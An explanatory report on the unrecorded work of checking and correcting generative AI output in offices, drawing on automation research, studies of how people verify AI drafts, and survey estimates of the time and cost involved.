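# Checking and correcting AI output in professional work

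## What is verification work, and why is it called hidden?

Verification work is everything a person does to decide whether AI output is fit to use: choosing what to check, finding evidence, comparing the output with it, correcting mistakes and approving the result. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction, now drafts memos, summaries, analyses and news articles in many kinds of office. A draft takes seconds or minutes to produce and may contain errors, so somebody has to check it before a client, a court or a reader relies on it. Much of this checking is hidden labor, meaning necessary work that nobody records, pays for or credits.

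### From draft to sign-off

In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst at a company that rents its offices receives a ten-page AI summary of a contract file. The file holds a lease, three later amendments and a folder of letters to and from the landlord. The analyst's manager wants to know by the end of the day what it would cost to end the lease early.

The summary contains well over a hundred statements of fact, and the analyst does not have time to check them all. The analyst first marks the notice period, the penalty and the dates, because a mistake in any of them would cost money, and skips the description of the building. Choosing these takes some knowledge of leases, since a newcomer might not know that the date a tenant may leave matters more here than the date the lease began.

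The analyst next looks for evidence. According to page 3 of the summary, the company must give twelve months' notice under clause 14. The analyst opens the lease and finds the same figure in clause 14. But the second amendment replaces that clause, changing the notice period to nine months and allowing the tenant to leave only on one of two fixed dates. The summary therefore has a wrong number and omits a condition. The analyst corrects the sentence on page 3, the cost estimate on page 7, which was based on twelve months of rent, and the opening paragraph, which repeats the estimate. Finally, the analyst adds their name to the document and sends it to the manager. This last step, in which a named person formally takes responsibility for a piece of work, is called sign-off.

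Checking a draft ends in a judgement about it, while correcting it ends in a change, though people often do both in one sitting. If the analyst checks forty statements and corrects three, a colleague who compares the two versions will see only the three corrections. A reviewer who tidies the wording on every page without opening the lease will produce a draft that looks more thoroughly reviewed than the analyst's. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that finding an error starts a new round of correction and rechecking. Feigh also cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified when the fix took more effort.

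AI output is also harder to check when a colleague ran the tool. An analyst who ran it knows which files and instructions it was given, and can run it again with a missing amendment included. An analyst who receives the same output from a colleague may not know any of this, or even that a machine wrote it, and has to guess what the colleague has already checked. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from a global study that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure does not show how often they do so, but a recipient cannot assume that a colleague has checked the work. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move the task forward, so the recipient must repair it.

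### Why the work goes unseen

Verification work is hidden partly because timesheets and budgets don't record it. The analyst's timesheet has a line for the lease and the department's budget has a line for the software licence, but neither has a line for checking the thirty-seven statements that turned out to be correct. In *Botsitting*, the blogger rawveg quotes a June 2026 survey by Glean, a company that sells AI tools to workplaces, which defines botsitting as "the largely unrecognized, unbudgeted, and untracked labor of making AI usable". The term is broader than verification work, since it also covers writing prompts and giving the system background information. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, argue that organisations have to plan and pay for good oversight, and that a nominal "human in the loop", a person whose approval the process formally requires, is not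 enough.

The work also moves from one person to another. If the manager generated the summary and forwarded it, the manager saved a morning, but the analyst spent an afternoon checking it. Both may describe the tool accurately from their own experience, but anyone who asks only the manager will hear that it saves time.

When the finished memo proves accurate, the tool tends to get the credit. rawveg illustrates the problem with a task that once took a person twenty minutes and now takes five minutes of generation and fifteen of checking and correcting. The worker has saved no time, yet a productivity dashboard shows a task completed in five minutes, because the software logs its own use and not the time the analyst spends reading the lease elsewhere.

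Sociologists described this kind of problem long before generative AI. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) wrote, "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." People always see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, finished artifacts or a changed state of affairs, and which ones count depends on the context and is open to negotiation. Checking AI output is hard to see by any of these three. It involves no visible physical effort, the finished artifact is the AI draft with a few words altered, and if the draft was already right, nothing changes.

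In *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Star and Strauss's article, Nardi (1998) summarizes three forms of invisibility they discuss. Employers may treat a worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic workers. The work may fade into the background, as much of nursing does. Or both people and work may be reduced to a set of formal or quantitative indicators. The first form doesn't apply to the analyst, whose name is on the document. The other two fit well, because the checking looks like part of "doing the lease" and a count of summaries per week leaves it out.

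According to Nardi, organisations therefore plan around the work they can see and allot no time or staff to the rest. Nardi's example is the library at Apple Computer, which the company closed during budget cuts. Shortly before the closure, a senior executive who was shown the library remarked that the engineers should already know all this. A research or legal team is in a similar position when its managers cut its hours because first drafts now arrive faster. Nardi does not conclude that all work should be made visible, because visibility can also have drawbacks. An analyst whose employer began to log every check, for example, would gain some recognition but also come under a new form of surveillance.

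Part of what goes missing has an older name, articulation work, which Strauss uses in *Creating Sociological Awareness* for the work of fitting a project's many tasks together, "a supra-type of work". In *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, Bowker and Star define it as work done in real time to manage contingencies and get things back on track after something unexpected. They find it among head nurses, secretaries, parents and air traffic controllers. Tracing the amendment and carrying the new notice period through to page 7 is also articulation work.

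Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, applies the idea of articulation work to AI tools, though mainly to prompting, where people have to spell out things that a coworker would already understand. Larsen-Ledet separates mundane articulation, which only makes the output suitable, from productive articulation, which helps people think through the task itself. The distinction also applies to checking. Searching for the current version of a clause is mundane, but discovering that the lease has only two exit dates may change what the manager should be asking. Verification is only partly articulation work, however, because articulation work deals with things that have gone wrong, whereas the analyst also has to do many checks that find nothing wrong.

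### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The invisibility of checking matters more because checking is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why it is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks where automatic systems had taken over from human operators.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to automate the operator out of the system. The operator is left with every task the designer cannot think how to automate, which makes for an arbitrary collection of tasks with perhaps little support for doing them. The operator must watch the automatic system to see that it works properly and, when it does not, either call a more experienced colleague or take over.

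People are poor at monitoring automatic systems. Vigilance studies have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information that rarely changes. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Nobody can follow the computer's decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not adequate for making the decisions, it is unclear how a human should decide which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

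The operator is also poorly prepared to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and it is hard to retrieve when people seldom use it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one, and has to act when something is probably wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to acquire by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge noted a concern that the monitors of the day were relying on skills from their years as manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may therefore require the greatest investment in training, which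 Bainbridge suggests may be the final irony.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three domains where technology is critical, concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitoring a machine pay less attention to its output because it is usually right, and automation bias when they accept its output instead of searching for and weighing evidence themselves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the empirical work on both. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine failed to flag, and errors of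 commission, in which a person acts on the machine's mistake. The analyst makes an error of omission by never looking for the two fixed exit dates that the summary left out, and an error of commission by copying the twelve months into a letter to the landlord.

Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. This is a problem for any employer whose main safeguard is a reminder to "always check the output". But their review predates today's generative AI and covers automated and decision support systems, so it cannot by itself show how lawyers or editors behave with a written draft.

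### How far the control room resembles an office

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, applied Bainbridge's argument to generative AI tools, combining the older research with early user studies. They describe four ways people lose productivity: users shift from producing work to evaluating it, the tools rearrange the workflow in unhelpful ways, suggestions interrupt people during tasks, and automation makes simple tasks easier but difficult ones harder.

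The analogy with control room operators is strongest in the shift from producing to evaluating. People who write a summary come to understand the file along the way, while people who evaluate one have to acquire that understanding separately. Human factors researchers call this understanding situational awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, comprehending it and anticipating what comes next. One programmer in the studies that Simkute and colleagues collected could not immediately see errors in generated code, and attributed this to understanding it less well than self-written code. Simkute and colleagues also cite work suggesting that physicians with AI-generated records may become detached from a patient's history and then spend extra time on the records to compensate. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than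 what they had only read. An analyst who has read ten pages about a lease is thus somewhat like an operator who takes over a control room without having followed what was happening.

In other respects the two places are different. The draft and the lease do not change while the analyst is reading them, and the analyst can go back to page 3 as often as necessary. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display for a rare event, whereas checking a document is more active because the reader picks a claim and looks for its source. The "impossible task" also becomes more manageable, since nobody can follow a plant computer's decisions as it makes them but anyone with the file can look up a clause. Bainbridge ended by observing that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which favours the office as long as people there have enough time.

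Office work has no alarms to flag errors in generated text. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a wrong notice period in generated text reads as well as the right one would. Feigh likens the tools to a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, with few clues about where to look harder, and notes that people tend to find easily readable material more credible. Simkute and colleagues report that generated code can contain subtle bugs that a human programmer would not introduce, so an experienced reviewer's sense of where mistakes usually lie helps less than it would with a junior colleague's draft. Length adds to the problem. Some programmers skimmed the generated code or scanned it for familiar keywords and structures, and in a study of legal exams, those written with AI "were more likely to miss hidden issues".

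Much of this evidence comes from programmers using early versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Current systems make fewer mistakes, but by Bainbridge's reasoning this does not make the checker's job any easier, because operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time.

### When to stop checking

Writers generally know when a text is done, or at least good enough for its purpose. Feigh argues that checkers have no such obvious end point, because they cannot be sure whether the text contains a mistake, what kind it might be, or where. After finding one wrong notice period, the analyst cannot tell how many mistakes remain, and twenty correct statements in a row are little evidence that the next is correct. Checking the summary against the whole file would nearly settle whether any remain, but that is close to writing the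 summary again. Bainbridge reported a study by Ephrath in which operators duplicated work in this way and performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat is not there. Checking gets harder when AI helps people produce work they could not have judged unaided. In one study that Feigh cites, seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Checking is also discouraging because an hour of it may show only that nothing was wrong, whereas writing produces visible progress. People may also gradually become less vigilant when the tool usually performs well.

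So the analyst stops before the check is complete, because of a deadline, tiredness, or a private estimate that another half hour is not worth it. Feigh cites research in which people decided when to check by weighing what they stood to gain or lose. Whatever the analyst decides, their name stays on the document. Feigh traces this position to the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 used the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for cases where a human remains responsible while automation exercises the practical authority. Feigh concludes that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it. The analyst would therefore need the authority to send the ten pages back.

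## What do people do when they check AI output, and how thoroughly?

The analyst with the lease stopped checking at some point, and only the analyst knows which clauses went unread. Researchers who study checking also have trouble finding out what people skipped. They can watch people work, but this shows only what a few people did in one sitting. Most of the evidence comes from asking people, which can reach hundreds but depends on their memory and their willingness to admit to skipping checks.

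### Checking as observed

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers, mostly PhD students, use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Each participant brought a task they already planned to do with AI, such as finding literature, summarising a paper or learning about a new topic. They worked on it for 30 minutes over Zoom while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. The team told participants only that the study was about information seeking, because people are likely to check more if they know their checking is being studied.

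Prior knowledge had the most influence on what participants checked. When a response clashed with what they remembered of a paper, they opened the paper. They also grew suspicious when a bold statement had no reference, when a summary used language the paper's authors would not have used, or when a list had fewer items than the original. As a result, they selectively checked summaries of papers they knew but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant said of an unfamiliar research method, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." At another point in the session, the same person responded to an unfamiliar topic by looking for its sources.

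Participants also weighed the effort of a check against its value. Six of them noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One saw that the tool had written GPT-4 where the paper had GPT-4v, a related model, and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". But the same participant traced a vague mention of "prior research" back to its data, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset. This approach is reasonable as long as the person can tell which errors matter.

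Six participants said they put off verifying material until they needed it for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. They also cite research in which information people initially believed continued to influence their reasoning.

A successful check could reduce later checking. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT, looked up a quotation in the source paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant judged it correct and did not check the next two quotations, or the one before it. Strictly speaking, the quotation was inaccurate, because ChatGPT had joined two passages into one that does not appear in the paper.

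In a study of 16 people by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, participants mostly checked AI output outside the tool, using Google, Google Scholar or the paper itself. None of the Gemini users tried its double-check function. The study describes seven checking strategies, with cases where each worked or failed, but gives no success rates, which would mean little for so few people. One strategy was to ask the tool again. A participant who asked whether a paper covered a particular impairment got a usable answer, but another who asked three times for sources in a new research area received invented references in perfect academic format.

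Even when people thought aloud, observers missed most of their quick decisions not to verify AI output, because thinking aloud captures only conscious decisions.

### Checking as reported

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers reported thinking critically in 555 of 936 usable examples of AI-assisted tasks, or 59%. The share in which they examined the output closely is probably lower, because critical thinking also includes setting a goal and refining a prompt, and because the researchers had first shown participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code.

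For each task, workers rated on a five-point scale their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (logistic regression coefficient −0.69). The odds were about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in oneself and about 36% higher for each additional point of confidence in evaluating the output. These are associations between answers to one questionnaire, so they cannot show that confidence in the AI causes people to check less. Some of that confidence may also be deserved, because people often use AI for things it does well.

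General trust in AI was not significantly associated with critical thinking once the analysis controlled for confidence in the particular task, so the same person may scrutinise one output and accept another unchecked. The self-confidence result also fits the finding by Visani Scozzi and colleagues that people who could do the task themselves were more likely to examine the AI's version. Some workers who doubted their ability to do a task, such as writing a legal letter, accepted the output by default.

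Asked why they had not thought critically, 83 of the 319 workers mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 considered the task trivial. Another 58 described barriers to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough. Lack of time was a reason for 44, among them a sales representative whose daily quota left little room to "ponder over the result". Eleven said it was not their job, including a marketing worker who left verification to another part of the team. Microsoft Research interprets the survey as suggesting that people review output less critically on tasks they see as low-stakes than on higher-stakes ones. Lee and colleagues see a danger in this, because people also keep their judgement in practice through low-stakes tasks.

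Workers said AI reduced the effort of evaluating and quality checking in 55% of the examples that involved this work, compared with 69% to 79% for activities such as recalling facts, organising ideas and breaking down a problem.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) reported a May 2025 survey that asked 1,503 US adults from the general public an open question about whether they check AI results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% indicated checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, while 24% indicated checking rarely or not at all. "At least sometimes" would include a person who looked up one date last month. A quarter of the answers (226) described comparing the results with another source, though some people may have left this out of a short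 answer.

The 75% figure is compatible with Lockey and Gillespie's finding on unevaluated output, since many people probably check on some days and tasks and not on others. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 software engineering researchers for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*. The respondents emphasised human oversight and verification as a way to manage AI's risks, which shows what they consider good practice but not how often they open a source.

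About 11% of the answers Kelley and colleagues received came from people who check AI output when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. The researchers point out that this approach fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to detect.

### Making a draft safe to send

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviewees had to stand behind their documents, and they checked whether a draft was defensible enough to go to a client. By their accounts, getting a draft to that point was the hard part, and drafting rarely was. The researchers call this release work. It is narrower than articulation work, since one person can do it alone on a single document, and does it because someone outside the business will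 hold them responsible for the document.

At one law firm, several people were involved in checking AI output before release. A partner told staff to treat the output as a starting point and to go back to statutes and government reports, and a librarian checked the official gazette and the government printers for changes to legislation. A sales and marketing lead at an import business worked alone. The AI's answers seemed right but its links led to missing pages, so the lead had to research the subject again to find "reference points to defend" the claims. The lead already believed the answers and was looking for evidence that a client would accept.

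Much of the work people did before sending AI output concerned tone. A lawyer used AI to find a polite way of telling a client that their fees were four months overdue, and a sales lead edited emails until they "sound like me". This work protects relationships with clients, but it would not catch a wrong figure. Someone who has spent twenty minutes on an email's wording may feel that they have checked it, even if they haven't checked its facts.

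Some participants would not use AI for certain tasks. A research and development lead at a printing company would let AI analyse finances but never make financial decisions, and others used Google for statistics. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, and one participant avoided ChatGPT for current information because its data ended around September 2021. Some of these faults are now out of date, but businesses are still accountable to their clients.

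The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied social workers' use of AI tools that transcribe conversations and, in some cases, summarise them. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by the institute's associate director, reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking transcriptions while others spent hours.

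Some of the difference probably arises because some wanted only a transcript and others also wanted a summary. But Parker also considers it unclear how much review these outputs need, so neither group can know whether it is checking enough. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, while their views of the tools' accuracy and of what "human in the loop" means vary significantly. That responsibility is the same whether they check for a few minutes or several hours. They may face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

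### From a quick read to redoing the work

The methods people use differ mainly in how much the checker relies on the draft. They range from reading the draft and judging whether it is plausible to redoing the work almost without it. The table compares the main methods on four types of error. A fabrication is a statement or reference with no basis. An omission leaves out something that matters. Wrong emphasis makes true statements misleading as a whole, and wrong reasoning draws a conclusion that the facts do not support.

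| Method | Fabrications | Omissions | Wrong emphasis | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging plausibility | Only if they clash with what the reader knows | Only if the reader expects the missing item | Rarely | Obvious contradictions |
| Spot checks | Only in the statements chosen | No | No | Only if the checker reworks that step |
| Opening cited sources | Invented references and misreported claims | Only by reading beyond the cited passage | Sometimes, by the same wider reading | Rarely, since correct sources can support a bad inference |
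| Asking a second model | Often, unless both models make the same error | Sometimes, if it also has the source documents | Unreliably | Sometimes |
| Redoing the work | Yes | Yes, if the new work is complete | Usually | Usually |

**Judging plausibility** takes almost no effort and depends almost entirely on what the reader already knows. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had caught gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal ideation. They could compare the record with a conversation they remembered, whereas a colleague who took over the case would notice the gibberish but might well believe the report of suicidal thoughts. Judging plausibility also includes judging whether output suits its purpose. In Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 workers, 125 described testing output against clear criteria, such as whether it followed their instructions or whether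 code ran, and 77 applied looser standards, such as whether advice would work in a real care setting.

In a spot check, the checker picks some statements and compares them with the evidence. Suppose a summary contains 100 statements, five of them wrong, and the checker picks ten at random. There is about a 58% chance that all ten are correct and the check finds no errors. Choosing the statements that would do the most damage if wrong, as the analyst did with the notice period, is better than choosing at random, but the checker still learns little about the other ninety.

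Searching a source for wording from AI output can mislead. One of the 16 academics searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's response, and found nothing. A search for "mind perception" found the passage. Other participants' searches failed because the tool had reworded the source or they could not remember the exact phrase. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of fabrication. Even when the phrase does appear, the source may not support the claim.

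**Opening cited sources** involves three checks that people easily confuse: whether the source exists, whether it is reliable, and whether it supports the statement. The academics usually searched Google Scholar to see whether a source existed, and judged its reliability by the journal or the author's other publications. Checking support took the most work, because a title can look relevant when the paper is not. One participant explained that the tool had apparently matched a word in the prompt, "but I wouldn't know that until I really checked the paper".

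People who open a source can still make mistakes if they trust a wrong label on the page. A participant using Consensus, an AI tool for searching research, opened a paper that the site had wrongly marked as a systematic review, and discarded it because they wanted no systematic reviews. The finished work would not show this error, because the paper would be missing from it. Few people seem to check the sources. Only 23 of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey described examining the references that the AI gave, compared with 114 who described cross-checking against other material, a group that includes people who relied on their own expertise.

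Some professionals check an answer by asking another model. One financial consultant in the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews gave the same prompt to three tools. An academic studying regulation was reassured when Gemini and ChatGPT had "some common answer". Agreement is only moderate evidence that an answer is right, because models learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same mistake. When the answers differ, the person still has to choose between them. A lawyer who challenged a tool's answer got a different version and wondered which story to believe.

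A second model helps more when it works from the original document. Some of the academics distrusted an AI tool's description of a paper, so they downloaded the paper and had ChatPDF, a tool that answers questions about uploaded files, summarise it, which worked but was cumbersome. Models have improved much since these studies, and a current one will probably find more errors of logic and arithmetic in a draft, but it can't check the draft against the lease if it receives only the draft.

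People checking AI output rarely redo a whole document, but they do redo parts of it. An academic trying to understand a formula asked ChatGPT for a worked example, did not trust the arithmetic, and ran the values in a programming environment. Recalculating tests the reasoning directly, which checking sources does not. The equivalent for a summary is to read the whole file and decide what the summary should include.

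Only a person with some expertise can check AI output. A trainer in the power sector warned that people who use AI outside their own field "cannot review it". Another participant in the same interviews had used AI to contribute to a proposal in an area where they had "no deep experience", and thought the contribution was better than that of many people with experience. It may have been, but someone without deep experience has few ways to tell.

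### Why omissions are hardest to find

Most checking starts when a reader doubts a sentence in the draft and looks it up or asks where it came from. Checking this way misses omissions, because there is no sentence to doubt. The analyst could confirm every statement in the lease summary and still not learn of the two exit dates. Spot checks miss omissions for the same reason, as does checking only what looks suspicious.

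To notice that something is missing, a person needs an independent idea of what should be there. That idea can come from the source or from expertise. One of the academics saw that the AI had merged two list items by noticing that the paper listed them separately. A property lawyer expects a lease to say when the tenant may leave, and so would look for that term. A checklist tells a less experienced person some of what to look for, but it covers only what its author foresaw. An unusual condition in a landlord's letter would not be on any checklist, so a person would have to read the letters to find it.

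AI responses that open by paraphrasing the request can also make it harder to notice what they leave out. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an illusion of relevance. One participant asked for papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The first response mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but then listed papers that were not about it. The participant noticed only when a second response also left out storytelling. They first suspected their own prompt, which had used the word "narratives", and had to go back through the conversation to see that storytelling papers had been missing from the start.

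Wrong emphasis is similarly hard to catch, because each sentence may be accurate. Parker suggests that low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than plainly inaccurate content. If a tool tends to describe mothers' and fathers' difficulties in slightly different terms, the wording of any one summary will look ordinary. The pattern shows up only when someone compares many summaries, which a social worker checking one case at a time doesn't do.

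Checking a document is harder for people who were not present at the events it records. A social worker who checks a summary the same afternoon can still remember what a parent said, but a family court judge has only the document. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice.

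Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews, and the official who decides the claim reads the summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and that 45 failed. The asylum seeker is best placed to notice a missing event, but may only correct the record of the interview and may not see the summary.

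## How much time does checking take, and whose time is it?

Suppose a consultant usually spends three hours writing a client report, and a colleague spends half an hour checking it. With AI, the consultant has a draft in one hour, but it gives figures without sources and includes a section that doesn't suit the client, so the colleague needs two hours to check and repair it. The consultant saves two hours and the colleague loses one and a half, so the firm saves half an hour.

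The consultant spent two hours less on the report, a reduction of two thirds, but the total time spent on it fell by only half an hour, or a seventh. A firm that asks only the consultant will record four times the true saving.

Small changes turn the saving into a loss. If a second colleague also has to spend an hour and a half sorting out the draft, the firm loses an hour overall. Even with only one colleague, the firm can lose money while saving time. If the consultant's time costs $50 an hour and the colleague's costs $100, the firm saves $100 of the consultant's time but spends an extra $150 on the colleague's. Reviewers are often senior to the people whose work they review, so a difference in pay like this is not unusual.

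The total also depends on who does the checking. Suppose the consultant spends 45 minutes finding the sources and cutting the unsuitable section, and the colleague can then read the report in half an hour as before. The report takes two and a quarter hours in all, which saves the firm an hour and a quarter. But the consultant also saves only an hour and a quarter, instead of two hours, so a consultant whose manager rewards speed has a reason to leave the checking to the colleague.

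To work out the net saving, a firm would need to know how long the drafter would have taken without AI, how long the drafter took with it, and how much extra time everyone else spent on the result, including time spent later repairing errors that got through review. Some employers instead track how heavily people use the tools, which is easier to measure. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared five weeks of AI use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, with the changes the engineers made to its code. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI providers count for billing. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more code changes. Agarwal and colleagues also note that a count of code changes misses review. An engineer who spent the week reading a colleague's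 AI-written code line by line could look idle on both measures.

### The workslop survey

In a widely reported online survey, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked full-time US desk workers about receiving and sending workslop in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Managers were more likely to say they had received it (54%) than employees who managed nobody (38.5%). More than half (53%) admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop.

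Recipients said each case took them an average of one hour and 51 minutes. They may have spent some of that time on things other than correcting text. Fortune (2025) reports that some managers redid a direct report's project or sent it back for heavy revision, while others spent time worrying about how to tell colleagues their work was poor.

BetterUp gives two sample sizes on the same page, 1,004 in the text and 1,150 in a footnote to a graphic. The text dates the survey to September, while a separate BetterUp infographic dates the larger sample to August and September. Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, described the survey as ongoing and used the larger number. The 1,004 people are probably a subset of the 1,150, but BetterUp does not explain the difference. The difference matters little for the main result, since a random sample of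 either size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The researchers combined the time people reported with their self-reported salaries and estimated a monthly cost of $186, which BetterUp describes as per employee. They also estimated that an organisation of 10,000 people would lose more than $9 million a year. But $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees is about $22 million a year. The two estimates agree only if the $186 applies to the people who received workslop, who made up 41% of the sample according to Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'*. Averaged over all employees, that would be about $76 a month.

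The estimate also treats all of the recipient's time, nearly two hours per case, as lost. Yet that is only about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly, which implies that the sender would have needed about an hour and a half. Someone had to do that work anyway, so the organisation loses only about 20 minutes per case on these figures, plus whatever time the sender spent producing the draft. The survey is therefore better evidence that work shifts from senders to recipients than that organisations lose $9 million. Even the 20 minutes depends on people's estimates of how long the sender would have taken.

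Later figures are similar. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the same group, including *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In that research, 38% of US desk workers reported receiving workslop and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That is about 47 minutes a week, or slightly fewer than two cases a month at the earlier rate. BetterUp's *Workslop*, a page for Canadian managers, draws on surveys of nearly 2,300 people in the US, Canada and the UK up to March 2026. Among the Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month.

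None of these surveys established that AI had produced the work. Recipients often have to infer it from the style, and some may blame AI for a memo that a colleague wrote badly. People also repaired colleagues' poor work before generative AI existed, and the surveys have no earlier figure for comparison. They cannot show how much of the 3.4 hours AI added.

### Weekly estimates from software companies

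Most of the 2026 estimates of how much time people spend checking AI output each week come from software companies with something to sell. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia for Glean. Glean uses the term "botsitting" for all the work of making AI usable. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects estimates from four other companies, and Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports one from Zapier.

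| Company | What it sells | Reported savings | Reported time checking or repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | AI tools for workplaces | 11 hours a week | 6.4 hours a week of botsitting, including 2.2 supervising output |
| Foxit | Document software | 4.6 hours a week for executives, 3.6 for other users | 4 hours 20 minutes for executives, 3 hours 50 minutes for other users |
| Workday | Personnel and finance software | 1 to 7 hours a week for 85% of employees | 37% of the time saved |
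| Zapier | Automation software | 92% say they are more productive | Up to 4.5 hours a week |
| Insightsoftware | Finance software | 1 to 5 hours a week for most users | Extra work "sometimes" for 63%, frequently for 20% |
| Sage | Accounting software | No figure in hours | 15 hours a week or more for 48% of finance professionals |

The numbers differ so much partly because the companies counted different things. Glean's 6.4 hours include 2.3 spent giving AI tools background information and 1.7 spent debugging, which often means changing the instructions and trying again. The 2.2 hours spent supervising output come closest to verification, although some debugging would count too. Sage's figure is probably also too broad, because some respondents seem to have included checks that finance departments did long before AI. According to Accounting Today, 19% of Sage's respondents spend more than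 30 hours a week on verification, which would leave little of a normal working week for anything else.

Glean and BetterUp also report different repair times. In Glean's survey, people who corrected or redid AI-assisted work spent an average of 19 to 23 minutes on each incident, depending on how heavily they used AI. BetterUp's figure is about five times as high. Both may be right, because Glean counted any correction, however small, whereas BetterUp asked only about work that the recipient already regarded as workslop. For the same reason, Glean's count of incidents shouldn't be multiplied by BetterUp's time per incident.

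Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved gives Glean's workers a net gain of 4.6 hours a week, but this may be too low, because respondents may already have allowed for some botsitting when they estimated their savings. Someone who says that AI cuts a four-hour task to two may be including half an hour of checking in the two hours. Hinds and colleagues encourage the subtraction by describing the gains as swallowed by botsitting.

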